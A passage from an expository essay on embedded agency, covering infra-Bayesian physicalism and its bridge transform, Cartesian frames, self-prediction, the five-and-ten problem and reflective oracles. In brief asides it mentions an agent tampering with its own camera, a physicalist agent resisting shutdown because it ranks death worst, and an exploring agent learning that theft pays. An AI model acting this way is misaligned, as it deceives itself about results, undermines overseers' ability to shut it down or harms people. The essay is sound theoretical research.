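This seems logically right, and the Cartesian predictor above is an example. But problems arise when the agent has to act on such a theory. Bensinger considers a Cartesian agent that wants real paperclips rather than the sight of them. He suggests that it might tamper with its own camera until it sees paperclips, and conclude that it has a godlike power to change the world. An agent with a bridge can distinguish making paperclips from altering its camera, because its theory contains both the paperclips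 and the camera.

A second objection was that a learner like AIXI would find the bridge on its own. The shortest program that fits its percepts might simulate a universe, then use a small function to find the learner's computer in it and read off the inputs. This could well happen, but the function works only while the computer exists. If the learner considers an action that would destroy the computer, the function returns nothing, and the learner must use another hypothesis. The reader who made the objection conceded that the result would be unpredictable.

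V_V, the commenter who defended Cartesian agents on the anvil problem, argued more generally that an intelligent agent will learn a model of itself whenever doing so helps it predict. V_V suggested that computable relatives of AIXI, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, can easily represent themselves as part of the environment. Bensinger was more pessimistic about repairing a Cartesian design gradually. He pointed out to another commenter that such an agent has no defined hypotheses about self-modification, so its programmers couldn't count on its intelligence to help with the repair.

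Another worry was that a physical agent might consider too narrow a range of hypotheses, since physics could turn out to be quite unlike today's theories. Bensinger took this seriously, noting that someone building such an agent around 1900 might have thought it safe to let it consider only arrangements of atoms.

The most constructive suggestion came from a reader who thought the agent could do without a separate bridge. The quine trick gives the agent the full text of its own program. The agent could then search a candidate universe, with no parts labelled in advance, for anything that provably turns inputs into outputs in the same way as that program. It would find its own transistors through this search.

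### Physics without a bridge

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, develop an idea of this kind into a mathematical theory. They start from the length of bridges, which they expect to be greater than in the example above. The laws of physics may be short, but a rule that picks out one computer in the universe and turns quantum fields into pixel values is probably longer than the laws.

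A few hundred bits could still matter. A Solomonoff learner makes up for them after a modest number of mistakes, but Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learners may take much longer. For example, if an agent is rewarded only for entering a whole password correctly, its learning time grows exponentially with the password's length. Rare mistakes can also be disastrous.

Kosoy also argues that Cartesian learners get physics wrong. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy asked the podcast host Daniel Filan to imagine someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. A Cartesian agent has to consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until every pixel is black, and that a constant of nature then changes. If the clause "when every pixel is black" takes 10 bits, this hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, and no evidence counts against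 it until the camera is first covered.

In the language of physics, the same clause would have to single out this camera from everything else in the universe, so its weight would be tiny. If Kosoy is right, an agent that leaves itself out of its physics becomes unsure of the laws of physics whenever its own senses do something simple.

Kosoy and Appel add that a Cartesian agent can't make use of theories about its own origin. People treat the fact that evolution explains their existence as evidence for the theory, which they then use to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics. A Cartesian agent takes its existence as given, so it can't count explaining that existence in a theory's favour.

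Long bridges may also make an agent easy to deceive. Suppose that intelligent beings in some other universe simulate the agent's surroundings and record the results somewhere very easy to describe. The hypothesis that the agent lives in their simulation then needs only a short bridge. Kosoy points out that if this hypothesis saves 100 bits, it gains a factor of 2^100 over the hypothesis that the agent lives in the ordinary world. The simulators could then add false predictions designed to provoke an action that the agent can't undo. The universal prior doesn't rule this out, though it sounds far-fetched and requires the agent to work out a good deal about the simulators' motives.

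Kosoy and Appel propose that the agent's hypotheses describe the universe from nobody's point of view. To get predictions, the agent searches each hypothetical universe for places where its own source code is running. If the code is running there with a certain input, the agent should expect to see that input.

### The bridge transform

For this to work, the theory needs a criterion for when a universe is running a program. Under Kosoy's criterion, a universe is running a program if the universe would be different had the program given a different output.

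The formal definition uses four ingredients.

- Γ is the set of computational universes. Each member y assigns an output to every program on a finite list. Most members get some of the outputs wrong, and the agent may not know which is correct.
- Φ is the set of possible physical histories x. Each hypothesis can choose its own set, so one may describe atoms and another tennis balls. (*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* extends the approach to observers in quantum theory.)
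- Θ is the agent's joint belief about Γ and Φ. It is a set of contributions, which are like probability distributions except that the numbers may add up to less than 1. The agent doesn't rank the contributions by likelihood. It judges each policy by the worst expected loss that any of them gives.
- α is a subset of Γ, made up of the computational universes that the physical facts leave open.

If every member of α gives the same output for a program, the program is running. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism (2025)*, a follow-up to Kosoy and Appel's work, illustrates this with 7 × 9. A universe leaves the answer open only if nobody in it ever works out 7 × 9 or enters it into a working calculator, and no 63 objects ever lie in a 7-by-9 grid.

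The bridge transform takes the belief Θ about pairs (y, x) and returns a belief Br(Θ) about triples (y, α, x). A contribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) if it passes two tests:

1. θ(y, α, x) > 0 only if y is a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the contribution θ_s belongs to Θ, where θ_s(y′, x) = Σ θ(y, α, x), summed over all y and α such that s(y) = y′ and y′ is in α.

The first test requires the correct computational universe to be one of those that physics leaves open. The second test takes each triple and replaces y with some other computational universe. It discards the result if the new universe isn't in α, and otherwise requires the agent's original belief to allow the result. So if physics leaves an output open, changing that output must not contradict anything the agent believes about physics.

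Kosoy illustrates the tests with an agent that may find itself in a red room or a green room and has to raise one of its arms. Program R computes what the agent does on seeing red, and program G computes what it does on seeing green. An output of 0 means the agent raises its left arm, and 1 means it raises its right. The possible outputs give four computational universes, 00, 01, 10 and 11, with R's output written first.

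Suppose the agent believes that the arm it physically raises is always the one R chooses, and believes nothing else about the outputs. In a history where the left arm goes up, the set α = {00, 10} fails the second test, because swapping 00 for 10 gives a world where R chooses the right arm but the left arm rises, which the agent's belief excludes. The set {00, 01} passes because R chooses left in both members. Since R's output is the same in every member, R is running. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the agent will see a red room, even though it has no separate rule for what the agent sees.

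| Set α, when the left arm rises | Allowed? | What is running |
|---|---|---|
| {00, 10} | No | – |
| {00, 01} | Yes | R only |
| {00} or {01} | Yes | R and G |

Whether a program runs can also be a matter of degree. Suppose there is only one program, and the left arm rises with probability 0.9 if its output is 0 and with probability 0.2 if its output is 1. Kosoy and Appel prove that the greatest probability the transform allows for the program not running is 1 minus the distance between the distributions for the two outputs. Here the distance is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the probability that the program doesn't run is at most 0.3.

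In this theory, the agent has its own program in full but starts with no description of the machine that runs it, which it has to infer. This removes the need for the bridge. Kosoy and Appel also give a reason to doubt V_V's expectation that a capable Cartesian agent would learn the physicalist view unaided. To express that view as a Cartesian hypothesis, the agent has to include its own source code in the hypothesis, so a complicated agent gives the view very little weight at first and needs a lot of data to reach it. For AIXI, the code would be infinitely long. Kosoy later told Filan that an agent with access to a powerful enough computer might avoid this problem by referring to a short version of its code.

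### Why ordinary probability fails here

A set of contributions is harder to work with than a single probability distribution, and a reader of Kosoy and Appel asked whether the theory needs the set. Kosoy replied that with an ordinary distribution, the bridge transform degenerates and implies, more or less, that every program is always running.

A small example shows why. Take one program with output 0 or 1, and an agent that gives each output a probability of 1/2, whatever happens physically. Nothing physical depends on the program, so one would expect the transform to allow that it isn't running. If it isn't running, α is {0, 1} and both outputs are open. The second test then lets us swap every 1 for a 0, which gives output 0 a probability of 1. But the agent gives it only 1/2, so the test fails. A full distribution, with probabilities that add up to 1, can pass only if α is always {0}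 or {1}, which means the program is running.

If the agent is completely uncertain about the output, its belief includes every distribution over 0 and 1. The swap then leads to something the belief already contains, so the program need not run. An agent that is certain of the output is in the same position as an agent with fixed odds. As Kosoy says, the answer to whether the universe is running 2 + 2 is always yes.

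The agent must have the same sort of uncertainty about its own future actions. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the contributions in which its program behaves according to that policy. If it had already assigned fixed probabilities to its actions, most policies would contradict its beliefs.

### Preferences about programs

Each hypothesis can have its own kind of physics, so a goal that refers to quarks or tennis balls needs a new bridge for each one that defines what counts as a quark or a tennis ball. Kosoy and Appel therefore define losses over computations. An agent that wants diamonds has to adopt a model of physics in which diamonds are well defined, then prefer universes that run the part of that model in which diamonds are plentiful. A selfish agent prefers universes that run its own code with pleasant inputs.

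Some people will dislike the consequences of this. The agent doesn't distinguish between a diamond and a simulation of one, or care how many copies of a computation are running. Kosoy defends the second point by asking where one copy ends and another begins. Two servers in separate rooms seem to run two copies of a program, but it is much less clear how many copies are running on a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors.

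The agent also has to decide which runs of its program count as its own choices. Someone might run its code with false memories, and an agent that took such cases fully into account could never trust its memory enough to learn anything. Kosoy and Appel's agent counts a run as its own choice only if the universe also ran its code at every earlier step in that run's memory. It treats any other run as an external event.

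### The monotonicity principle

In the two-room example, the transform allowed both {00, 01}, where G isn't running, and {00}, where it is. The agent can be sure that R is running, but never that G isn't. Kosoy and Appel accept this because any description of the world might be a coarse version of a finer one. For example, G could be running on something smaller than quantum fields.

Combined with worst-case reasoning, this restricts what the agent can want. Suppose it assigns a loss of 5 to universes that run G and 0 to the rest. Whatever policy it considers, the worst case is that G is running somewhere, so it always expects a loss of 5 and its dislike of G never affects its choices. The only preferences that make a difference satisfy the monotonicity principle:

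L(y, α) ≤ L(y, α′) whenever α is a subset of α′.

A smaller α means more programs are running, so extra programs can never make things worse. For the two rooms, running one program can't be worse than running neither, and running both can't be worse than running one.

It follows that no outcome is worse than the destruction of everything, and that adding a separate world never makes things worse, however miserable its inhabitants. A selfish agent has to treat death as the worst possible outcome, which Kosoy and Appel note would make it harder to get the agent to shut down. Most people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing, and in a later review Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

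Kosoy and Appel offer four responses, roughly in order of how plausible they find them.

- Humans aren't perfect physicalists, since nothing in their evolution required them to be, so their preferences needn't obey the principle.
- The formalism is wrong somewhere. It could drop the extra sets α, but they expect this to damage the agent's ability to learn.
- An agent can never be certain that death is the end. If it gives some weight to an afterlife, it may rank death above the very worst outcomes.
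- The principle is correct, and people should accept its consequences.

The first response is psychologically plausible, but it means the theory can't describe the people whose wishes an AI should serve. The third is clever, but it attributes a belief in a possible afterlife to someone who may just think that constant agony is worse than not existing.

Kosoy and Appel also ask how much harm the principle would do in practice if an AI adopted a person's preferences after adjusting them to fit the principle. They expect the results to be close to what the person wants in all probable scenarios, because the AI would go wrong mainly when every option was already terrible. One exception they mention is an AI that serves several people, which might create a separate world for each of them and fail to count it as a loss if Alice's world contained atrocities against Bob.

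### A version without monotonicity

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* takes up the second response by introducing a conservative bridge transform; its author credits the mathematics to Kosoy. The transform keeps only the contributions with the largest possible sets α, then adds back what a well-formed belief needs. In the two-room example, it keeps {00, 01} and drops {00} and {01}. The agent can now be confident that G isn't running, so it can meaningfully want G not to run. A selfish agent can also care about all its copies that have different experiences, whereas only the best-off copy mattered under the loss function Kosoy and Appel had proposed.

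The modified transform lacks a property that the original had. When an agent narrows its beliefs, the original transform never adds a possibility that it had previously excluded. The post gives a counterexample for the modified version with one physical history and two computational universes, which we can think of as the two outputs of a single program. An agent that knows nothing about the output or its links to physics is certain that the program isn't running. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running.

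This may be less absurd than it looks. Kosoy and Appel had already observed that when an agent learns a mathematical fact, the fact is recorded in the physical universe, because the agent is part of that universe. The initial confidence is harder to defend. It seems odd for complete ignorance to lead to certainty that physics and computation are unrelated, whereas the original transform left every combination open.

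Kosoy and Appel expected the change to damage learning, but whether it does is still unknown because neither version has a theory of learning. Their paper proves no bounds on the agent's losses. Kosoy told Filan that a simple bound should be provable: if the agent can find out by experiment which universe it is in, without incurring losses, it should do about as well as if it had known from the start. Without such results, nobody can say how much decision loss an agent avoids by locating itself in its physics, or whether that benefit justifies the computation. The 2025 post describes the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. It also notes that any formal guarantee will need assumptions, such as that the agent's memory is uncorrupted. That assumption may not hold for a warehouse robot with an overheating processor.

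## Modelling oneself as a smaller agent inside the body

An agent that has found its own program in the physical world must still decide how much of the surrounding machinery to count as part of itself. The warehouse robot could count the whole machine, including its arm and motors, or it could use a subagent model and count only a smaller decision-maker inside it.

Scott Garrabrant, co-author of the *Embedded Agency* survey, developed a theory called Cartesian frames that makes precise the choice of where to draw the line between agent and environment. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) treats that line as a way of dividing up the world, so one can draw many lines through the same world and compare them.

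### Options, circumstances and worlds

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a table in which each row is an option open to the agent, each column is a state the environment might be in, and each entry is the world in W that results. It is written C = (A, E, ·), where A is the set of options, E is the set of environment states, and a · e is the world that follows when the agent takes option a in state e. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) present this as a generalisation of the matrices that decision theorists use to lay out a choice.

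The table contains no goals and no probabilities. It covers only what the agent could do, so the basic question is what the agent can guarantee. If S is a set of worlds, the agent can ensure S when at least one row lies entirely inside S:

S ∈ Ensure(C) if some a in A has a · e ∈ S for every e in E.

The agent can prevent S if some row contains no world in S, and it controls S if it can both ensure and prevent S. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella controls whether they have one, but not whether it rains. Garrabrant adds a column in which a meteor hits the Earth before this person is born. They now control nothing, because every row contains a world where the meteor hits. One can recover the ordinary notion of control by deleting that column, an operation called assuming.

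### An arm that may need oil

Suppose the robot has to pick up a parcel. It chooses whether to grasp and whether to oil its arm first, and the weather is either damp or dry. A grasp succeeds if the arm is oiled or the weather is dry. If the whole machine counts as the agent, the frame has four rows and two columns.

| Option | Damp | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and grasp | Success | Success |
| Grasp only | Failure | Success |
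| Oil only | Failure | Failure |
| Neither | Failure | Failure |

The first row contains only successes, so the whole agent can ensure success. It can also prevent success by not grasping.

Suppose the robot thinks of itself as the part that decides whether to grasp, and regards the oiling as something that happens to its arm. Garrabrant and colleagues call this externalising. Let x be the choice about grasping, y the choice about oiling and z the weather, and let f(x, y, z) be the resulting world. The whole agent chooses the pair (x, y) and the environment supplies z. After externalising, the agent chooses only x and the environment supplies the pair (y, z). The function f stays the same because the arm works as it did before.

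| Option | Oiled, damp | Oiled, dry | Not oiled, damp | Not oiled, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Success | Success | Failure | Success |
| Don't grasp | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |

Neither row is all successes, so the remaining decider can't ensure success, although it can still ensure failure. If the arm is oiled half the time and the weather is damp half the time, independently, each column has a probability of 1/4. Grasping then succeeds with probability 3/4, compared with 1 for the whole agent. If a success is worth 1 and oil is free, the robot loses 1/4 by thinking of itself this way. (The odds are an addition to the theory. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities over environments to future work.)

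The actual loss depends on what the rest of the machine does. If a separate maintenance routine oils the arm every morning, the small decider's grasp always succeeds and it loses nothing, even though its table still has a column in which the grasp fails. If the routine has broken down, the grasp succeeds only in dry weather and the decider loses 1/2.

### Finding out instead of deciding

Garrabrant and colleagues also define a version of externalising in which the remaining decider can take the externalised part into account. The robot then has four possible rules, including "grasp only if the arm is oiled". The best of them still succeeds 3/4 of the time, because a robot with an unoiled arm does no worse by trying than by not trying.

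Seeing the oil becomes useful when the penalty for failure is large. Suppose a dropped parcel has a payoff of −2. A robot that always grasps gets 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4 on average. One that grasps only when its arm is oiled gets 1/2, since it succeeds half the time and never drops anything. The whole agent still gets 1.

The whole agent can't use such a rule because, as Garrabrant proves, an agent can't both observe and control the same fact if the table has at least one column. In this theory, an agent observes a fact if it can make any choice depend on that fact. If the robot could observe a fact it controlled, it could adopt the self-contradictory rule "oil the arm if it will be unoiled, and leave it unoiled if it will be oiled". So when the robot treats the oiling as outside itself, it can find out the state of the arm but no longer decides it.

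The simple version of externalising leaves fewer options to compare. A robot with ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 options, but only four if it leaves eight of those choices to other routines. The model stays the same size, though, since both tables above have eight entries. It shrinks when the decider merges columns that give the same results. In three of the four columns above, grasping works and not grasping doesn't, so the decider can combine them into "the arm will work" and call the fourth "the arm will stick". The table then has four entries, and the decider can ignore oil and weather as long as it knows that the arm works three times out of four.

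### Why a subagent can ensure no more

Externalising is one of two ways to get a subagent. The other is committing, which deletes rows from the table. If the robot commits to oiling its arm every time, it keeps the first and third rows of the original table and can still ensure success. If it commits to never oiling, its best chance of success falls to 1/2.

Garrabrant describes a subagent in general as an agent playing a game whose stakes are another agent's possible choices. For instance, a sales department helps determine what its company does, and the other departments are part of its environment. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent can be obtained from the larger agent by committing and then externalising, where either step may change nothing. To show that a subagent can't ensure more than the larger agent, it is therefore enough to show that neither step increases what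 an agent can ensure.

1. Committing deletes some rows and leaves the others as they were. If one of the remaining rows lies inside S, the same row was available to the larger agent.
2. Suppose that after externalising, option x ensures S. Then f(x, y, z) is in S for every y and z. Pick any y₀. The larger agent can choose the pair (x, y₀), and f(x, y₀, z) is in S for every z, so it can ensure S too.

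Hence Ensure(C) ⊆ Ensure(D) whenever C is a subagent of D, except when C has rows but no columns, which is never true of a real robot. In that case the second step has no y₀ to pick. Such a table counts as ensuring everything, even the impossible, because it has no column to serve as a counterexample, and the formal definition makes it a subagent of every agent.

Garrabrant (2020) proves a more general result in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*. Suppose a function g maps each option a of C to an option g(a) of D, and a function h maps each environment state e of D to a state h(e) of C. If taking a in state h(e) always gives the same world as taking g(a) in state e, then D can ensure everything that C can. In the arm example, g could map "grasp" to "oil and grasp", and h could map "damp" to "oiled, damp".

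The result limits guarantees, not performance. A robot with 1,024 options may still be comparing them when the parcel has gone past. A small decider with four options and a reliable maintenance routine could easily do better, because its modelling takes much less computation.

### When a simpler self-model costs nothing

An abstraction of a system discards some information about it but keeps what is needed to answer certain questions. A street map, for example, leaves out potholes but still shows which roads meet. Similarly, if a simple self-model gives the same answers as a detailed one to every question the agent will ask when it chooses, the agent makes the same choices and saves memory and computation without increasing its decision loss.

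In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent can ask for chocolate or not. The available snacks may be only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. If the agent values either fruit at 2 and chocolate at 3, it can ignore which fruit is available. The four situations then reduce to two, with or without chocolate, and asking for chocolate is still the best option. But if the agent comes to value oranges at 4 and still ignores the fruit, it gets 1 less than it could have whenever it asks for chocolate and could have had an orange instead.

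Suppose again that a routine oils the robot's arm every morning, and that the robot's self-model contains only the statement "my arm works", with nothing about joints, oil or weather. The robot only ever has to decide whether to grasp, and this model leads to the right decision in both damp and dry weather, so the robot loses nothing by leaving out the rest.

The robot then has to decide whether to skip maintenance, which would save time worth 0.1. In its model, the arm works whether or not it is maintained.

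| Plan | Value in the robot's model | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Oil as usual | 1 | 1 |
| Skip the oil | 1.1 | 1/2 + 0.1 = 0.6 |

The robot skips the oil and loses 0.4. It could not have predicted this from its records, because its model had been right about every grasp until then and had never been tested on an unoiled arm. To correct the model, the robot needs to add only that an unoiled arm works half the time. It can go on ignoring the joints.

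This makes it hard for an agent to know in advance that a simplification is safe, since it would have to foresee its own questions. Garrabrant and colleagues mention an older form of the difficulty, which the statistician Leonard Savage called the problem of small worlds. People choose by thinking about a world simple enough to hold in mind, but the best act in that small world may not be the best in a larger, more detailed one. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that frames will help people move between levels of detail, but they don't claim to have found a general guarantee that the same act will be best in both worlds, and the skipped oil suggests that there isn't one.

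### Flint's criticism of the agent model

Like most models of agency, the subagent model assumes a Cartesian agent with a fixed policy. In *Pitfalls of the agent model*, Alex Flint (2021) says he thinks this picture misleads people when they apply it to themselves, to each other and to the AI systems they design. He accepts that it works well for some machines, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, which runs the same program every time someone switches it on.

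In one of Flint's cases, someone has done harm and blames a fixed decision process inside them. Since they believe the process can't change, they set out to fight it, and then they distrust the actions they take to fight it too. Flint says they could simply act differently. They have assumed that their actions come from somewhere other than the part of them that is worrying about the harm.

In terms of frames, this person has externalised their own decisions. The whole person can ensure that they don't do the same thing again, but the worrier who remains after externalising can't. The remedy would be the opposite operation, internalising, which moves part of the environment back into the agent. (Why people have a sense of an inner decider in the first place is a separate question.)

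Flint also describes someone who puts off their tax return because they expect their judgment to be just as good next week. They overlook that each delay strengthens the habit of delaying. In another of his cases, designers assume that an AI system must have an unchanging decision procedure. They conclude that they must solve every philosophical and technical problem before they switch on the first powerful system, and they miss designs that people could keep adjusting.

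One reply is that a fixed policy can describe a changing person. Policies can depend on history, so "the more often I've delayed, the more likely I am to delay again" is a fixed policy. The procrastinator is wrong about which policy they follow, and a better agent model would correct the mistake. Flint also offers his cases as illustrations, without evidence that the agent model makes people procrastinate or hate themselves, and people could do both without any theory of agency.

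The reply fails for changes that bypass the agent's history of observations and actions, such as heat damage to a processor. Flint considers letting some actions and observations rewrite the policy, but argues that the basic theorems of reinforcement learning no longer apply if every part of the policy can change. His criticism therefore seems strongest for the physical changes that make an agent embedded.

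Cartesian frames avoid some of this because they don't assume that an agent is an object that persists over time. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a person before and after a commitment as two agents, the later one a subagent of the earlier. Likewise, if a processor burns out, one can draw up a new table with fewer rows. But somebody has to notice the damage and redraw the table, and a robot whose self-model leaves out its processor would have trouble doing so.

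### Free choice as a starting point

Every frame starts with a set of options that the agent can freely choose from. *ACI#6* (2023), a post that proposes a rival account, objects that this brings back the dualism that frames were supposed to remove. An embedded agent is a piece of the universe acting on other pieces, so it isn't clear what choosing would mean for it. On this view, formalising choice is as hard as formalising free will.

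The rival account describes agents entirely from outside, using mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about the state of one thing from the state of another. An object has a memory of something if its present state carries information about that thing's past, and a "prophecy" if it carries information about that thing's future. An object with a lot of information about its own future counts as autonomous. An individual learns the boundary of its self from experience. For example, it learns that some objects reach 1,000 kelvin, but it never remembers its own body doing so, because it wouldn't have survived. It comes to think of the part of the world that follows such special rules as its body.

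Garrabrant openly takes free choice as basic. He argues that the division into agent and environment is a frame placed on a naturalistic world, so people can use a frame without believing that the world itself is divided that way. Garrabrant and colleagues add that the idea fits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's standard definition of an act as a proposition that the agent can make true if he pleases. This shows that frames are no worse off than ordinary decision theory, but it doesn't explain what makes something an option for a physical object.

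*ACI#6* acknowledges that the alternative also has a drawback, because it doesn't try to answer what an agent should do. If the robot oils its arm every day, its decision never varies, so the mutual information between the decision and the state of the arm is zero. But the decision keeps the arm working. Seeing this requires comparing what happens with what would happen if the robot didn't oil the arm, and a table of options provides that comparison.

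Garrabrant's later theory of finite factored sets tries to do without the assumption. According to AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), it aims to model how things depend on one another without taking belief or agency as basic. A chess player's move, for instance, depends on a guess about the opponent's reply, and that reply depends on the move.

The objection seems right about where the difficulty lies. Externalising can move the oil, the arm and most of the computer into the environment, but some part of the machine always remains, and the table doesn't explain that part's choices. A robot that reasons with such a table will find physical causes for everything except its choice of row. Even if its program always oils the arm, the table must still include a row for leaving the arm unoiled, which the program and the laws of physics together rule out.

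## Agents that predict their own behaviour

A robot that is programmed to always oil its arm can work out from its program that it will oil its arm today. An agent that predicts itself this way doesn't have to treat its own choice as outside physics. But its prediction is also part of the world, and may change the choice it describes.

### Forecasts that make themselves false

Suppose the warehouse robot comes to a fork where a screen forecasts its next turn, either "left" or "right". The robot's program reads the screen and turns the other way, so either forecast will be false. This holds even if the forecaster has a perfect model of the program and can work out how the robot will respond to each forecast.

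The robot can run into the same problem alone. The quine trick gives it the full text of its own program, so it can run a forecasting program on that text and do the opposite of the forecast. If the forecasting program always gives an answer, it's wrong about this robot. If it works by simulating the robot step by step, it never gives an answer, because the simulated robot starts a simulation of its own. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, and Alan Turing used one to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

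The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even a machine obeying classical physics could not answer every question about its own future. In 1960 Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, applied a similar argument to people. Suppose a scientist predicts someone's choice from the state of their brain and shows them the prediction. Believing it would change the brain state it was based on. The scientist could allow for this change and find a prediction that would be true if the person believed it. But that prediction might be false if the person didn't believe it, so the person would not be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that people never have to accept a prediction of their own choice, even if the brain is deterministic.

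Whether a forecast can come true depends on how the agent responds to it. At the fork, the robot could follow any of four rules.

| Robot's rule | Is "left" true if shown? | Is "right" true if shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | Yes | No |
| Always go right | No | Yes |
| Go where the screen says | Yes | Yes |
| Go the other way | No | No |

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an accurate predictor can control an agent by choosing which forecast to share from several that would come true if shared. For example, it can control a robot that goes wherever a screen predicts it will go. But the robot's rule for responding to forecasts determines which ones can come true, so an agent that can choose its rule in advance can pick one that benefits it.

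### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also make a bad choice because it has proved something true about itself. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. Demski and Garrabrant write the problem as two short programs that can refer to each other's text. The world's program, U, pays $5 if the agent takes the $5 note and $10 if it takes the $10 note. The agent's program, A, has three lines.

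1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5, even though the 10 is worth more. This is because it finds a proof of the sentence P, "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

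1. Suppose that P has a proof. The search eventually finds it.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so by its second line the agent takes the 5.
3. The world then pays 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well, because logic counts an "if" sentence as true whenever its first part is false.
5. A proof of P would therefore make P true. The agent's proof system can go through these steps too, so it can prove that a proof of P would make P true.
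6. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove this about a sentence can prove the sentence itself. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent's decision loss is 5, although everything it has proved is true. The robot that ignored heat could correct its choice from a log of shutdowns, but this agent never takes the 10, so it never sees evidence against P, and thinking for longer doesn't help either.

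An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. To evaluate taking the 5, it divides the probability that it takes the 5 and gets a particular result by the probability that it takes the 5. If it's certain that it will take the 10, both probabilities are zero, and 0/0 is undefined.

### Attempts at a repair

One repair, which Demski and Garrabrant consider, is to have the agent search for proofs about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take whichever action is best according to the proof it finds. In the simple world above, the agent takes the 10, because very short proofs show that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 10. But if someone rewrites the world's program so that it does the same thing in a more complicated way, these proofs get longer. The spurious proof stays about the same length, since it doesn't involve the details of the world, so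 the agent may find it first.

Another suggestion is that a physical agent can never be sure of its own action, because its hardware might fail. This gets rid of the 0/0, but the agent's expectations can still be unreasonable. Suppose the agent almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects turning right to go badly, because a damaged agent would do many other things badly too. An agent that turns left only for this reason has learned nothing about what is on the right.

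The agent could instead try every action now and then, which researchers call epsilon-exploration. If it picks a note at random 2% of the time, it takes the 5 in 1% of its choices and loses 5 cents per choice on average, but it learns from experience what each note is worth. It must not foresee when it is about to explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and ignore what it learns. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule under which an agent takes a different action if it is too sure of its next one.

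Exploration shows an agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. A rare random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or regards it as a freak event. The agent would then learn that stealing is worthwhile, but if it adopted stealing as a policy, the interviewer would see this in the program and not hire it.

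In the two-note problem, the simplest remedy is to leave the agent out of its own model. A Cartesian agent treats the world as a function that turns a note into a payment, compares 5 with 10, and takes the 10. It can't construct the spurious proof because its model doesn't contain its own program. Here the cruder self-model takes less computation and avoids a loss of 5. People seem to do something similar when they think only about the money. Someone who includes themselves may reach an odd conclusion, such as that they would have to be blind to take the 5, but they still take the 10. Demski and Garrabrant think this shows that human decision-making does something nobody yet understands. Leaving oneself out is less safe when the world contains copies or good predictors of the agent, because their behaviour gives information about the agent's own choice.

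### Reflective oracles

Another approach keeps the self-prediction but lets the agent answer with probabilities. At the fork, predictions of "left" and "right" both fail, but a forecast that gives odds might not.

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle can answer questions about programs, but not about programs that consult it. Those require a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation, and so on without end. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult that same oracle. The questions have the form "Is the probability that machine T outputs 1 greater than q?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than q and no if it's less. If the probability is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds keep its answers consistent.

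A machine D can be built to contradict the oracle's prediction of its output. D queries the oracle on whether the probability that D outputs 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, D outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

- If 1 − r were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to say yes every time. Then r would be 1 and 1 − r would be 0, a contradiction.
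- If 1 − r were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to say no every time. Then r would be 0 and 1 − r would be 1, another contradiction.
- If 1 − r is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random. It says yes half the time, and D outputs 1 half the time, as required.

The last case is a fixed point, meaning the answers produce exactly the behaviour they describe. If D's query uses 0.7 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning gives a fixed point in which the oracle returns yes 30% of the time and D outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

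D can only ask whether a probability is greater than some number, and the answer is random when the two are equal. D can therefore never confirm that its probability of outputting 1 is exactly 1/2, so it cannot defy that prediction by checking for it and then always outputting 1.

A reflective oracle also lets agents predict one another. If two rock-paper-scissors players could each foresee the other's move, each would change their own in response, and both forecasts would be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant note that game theory resolves this by having both players choose each move with probability 1/3, since neither can then do better by changing strategy. Players with a reflective oracle can reach this kind of solution by reasoning about each other as ordinary parts of the world.

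*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recounts how earlier researchers proved that reflective oracles exist and used them to add worlds containing other agents of the same kind to AIXI's list of hypotheses. Realizability can therefore hold in those worlds. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answers. But the program can't detect when its guesses have settled, so a robot couldn't safely act on them. Agents that use reflective oracles also need unlimited processing power, as Demski and Garrabrant say, and they know every consequence of their beliefs. This lets even a weak agent work out the odds of a much cleverer agent's choices, which no agent on a real processor can do.

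### Self-AIXI

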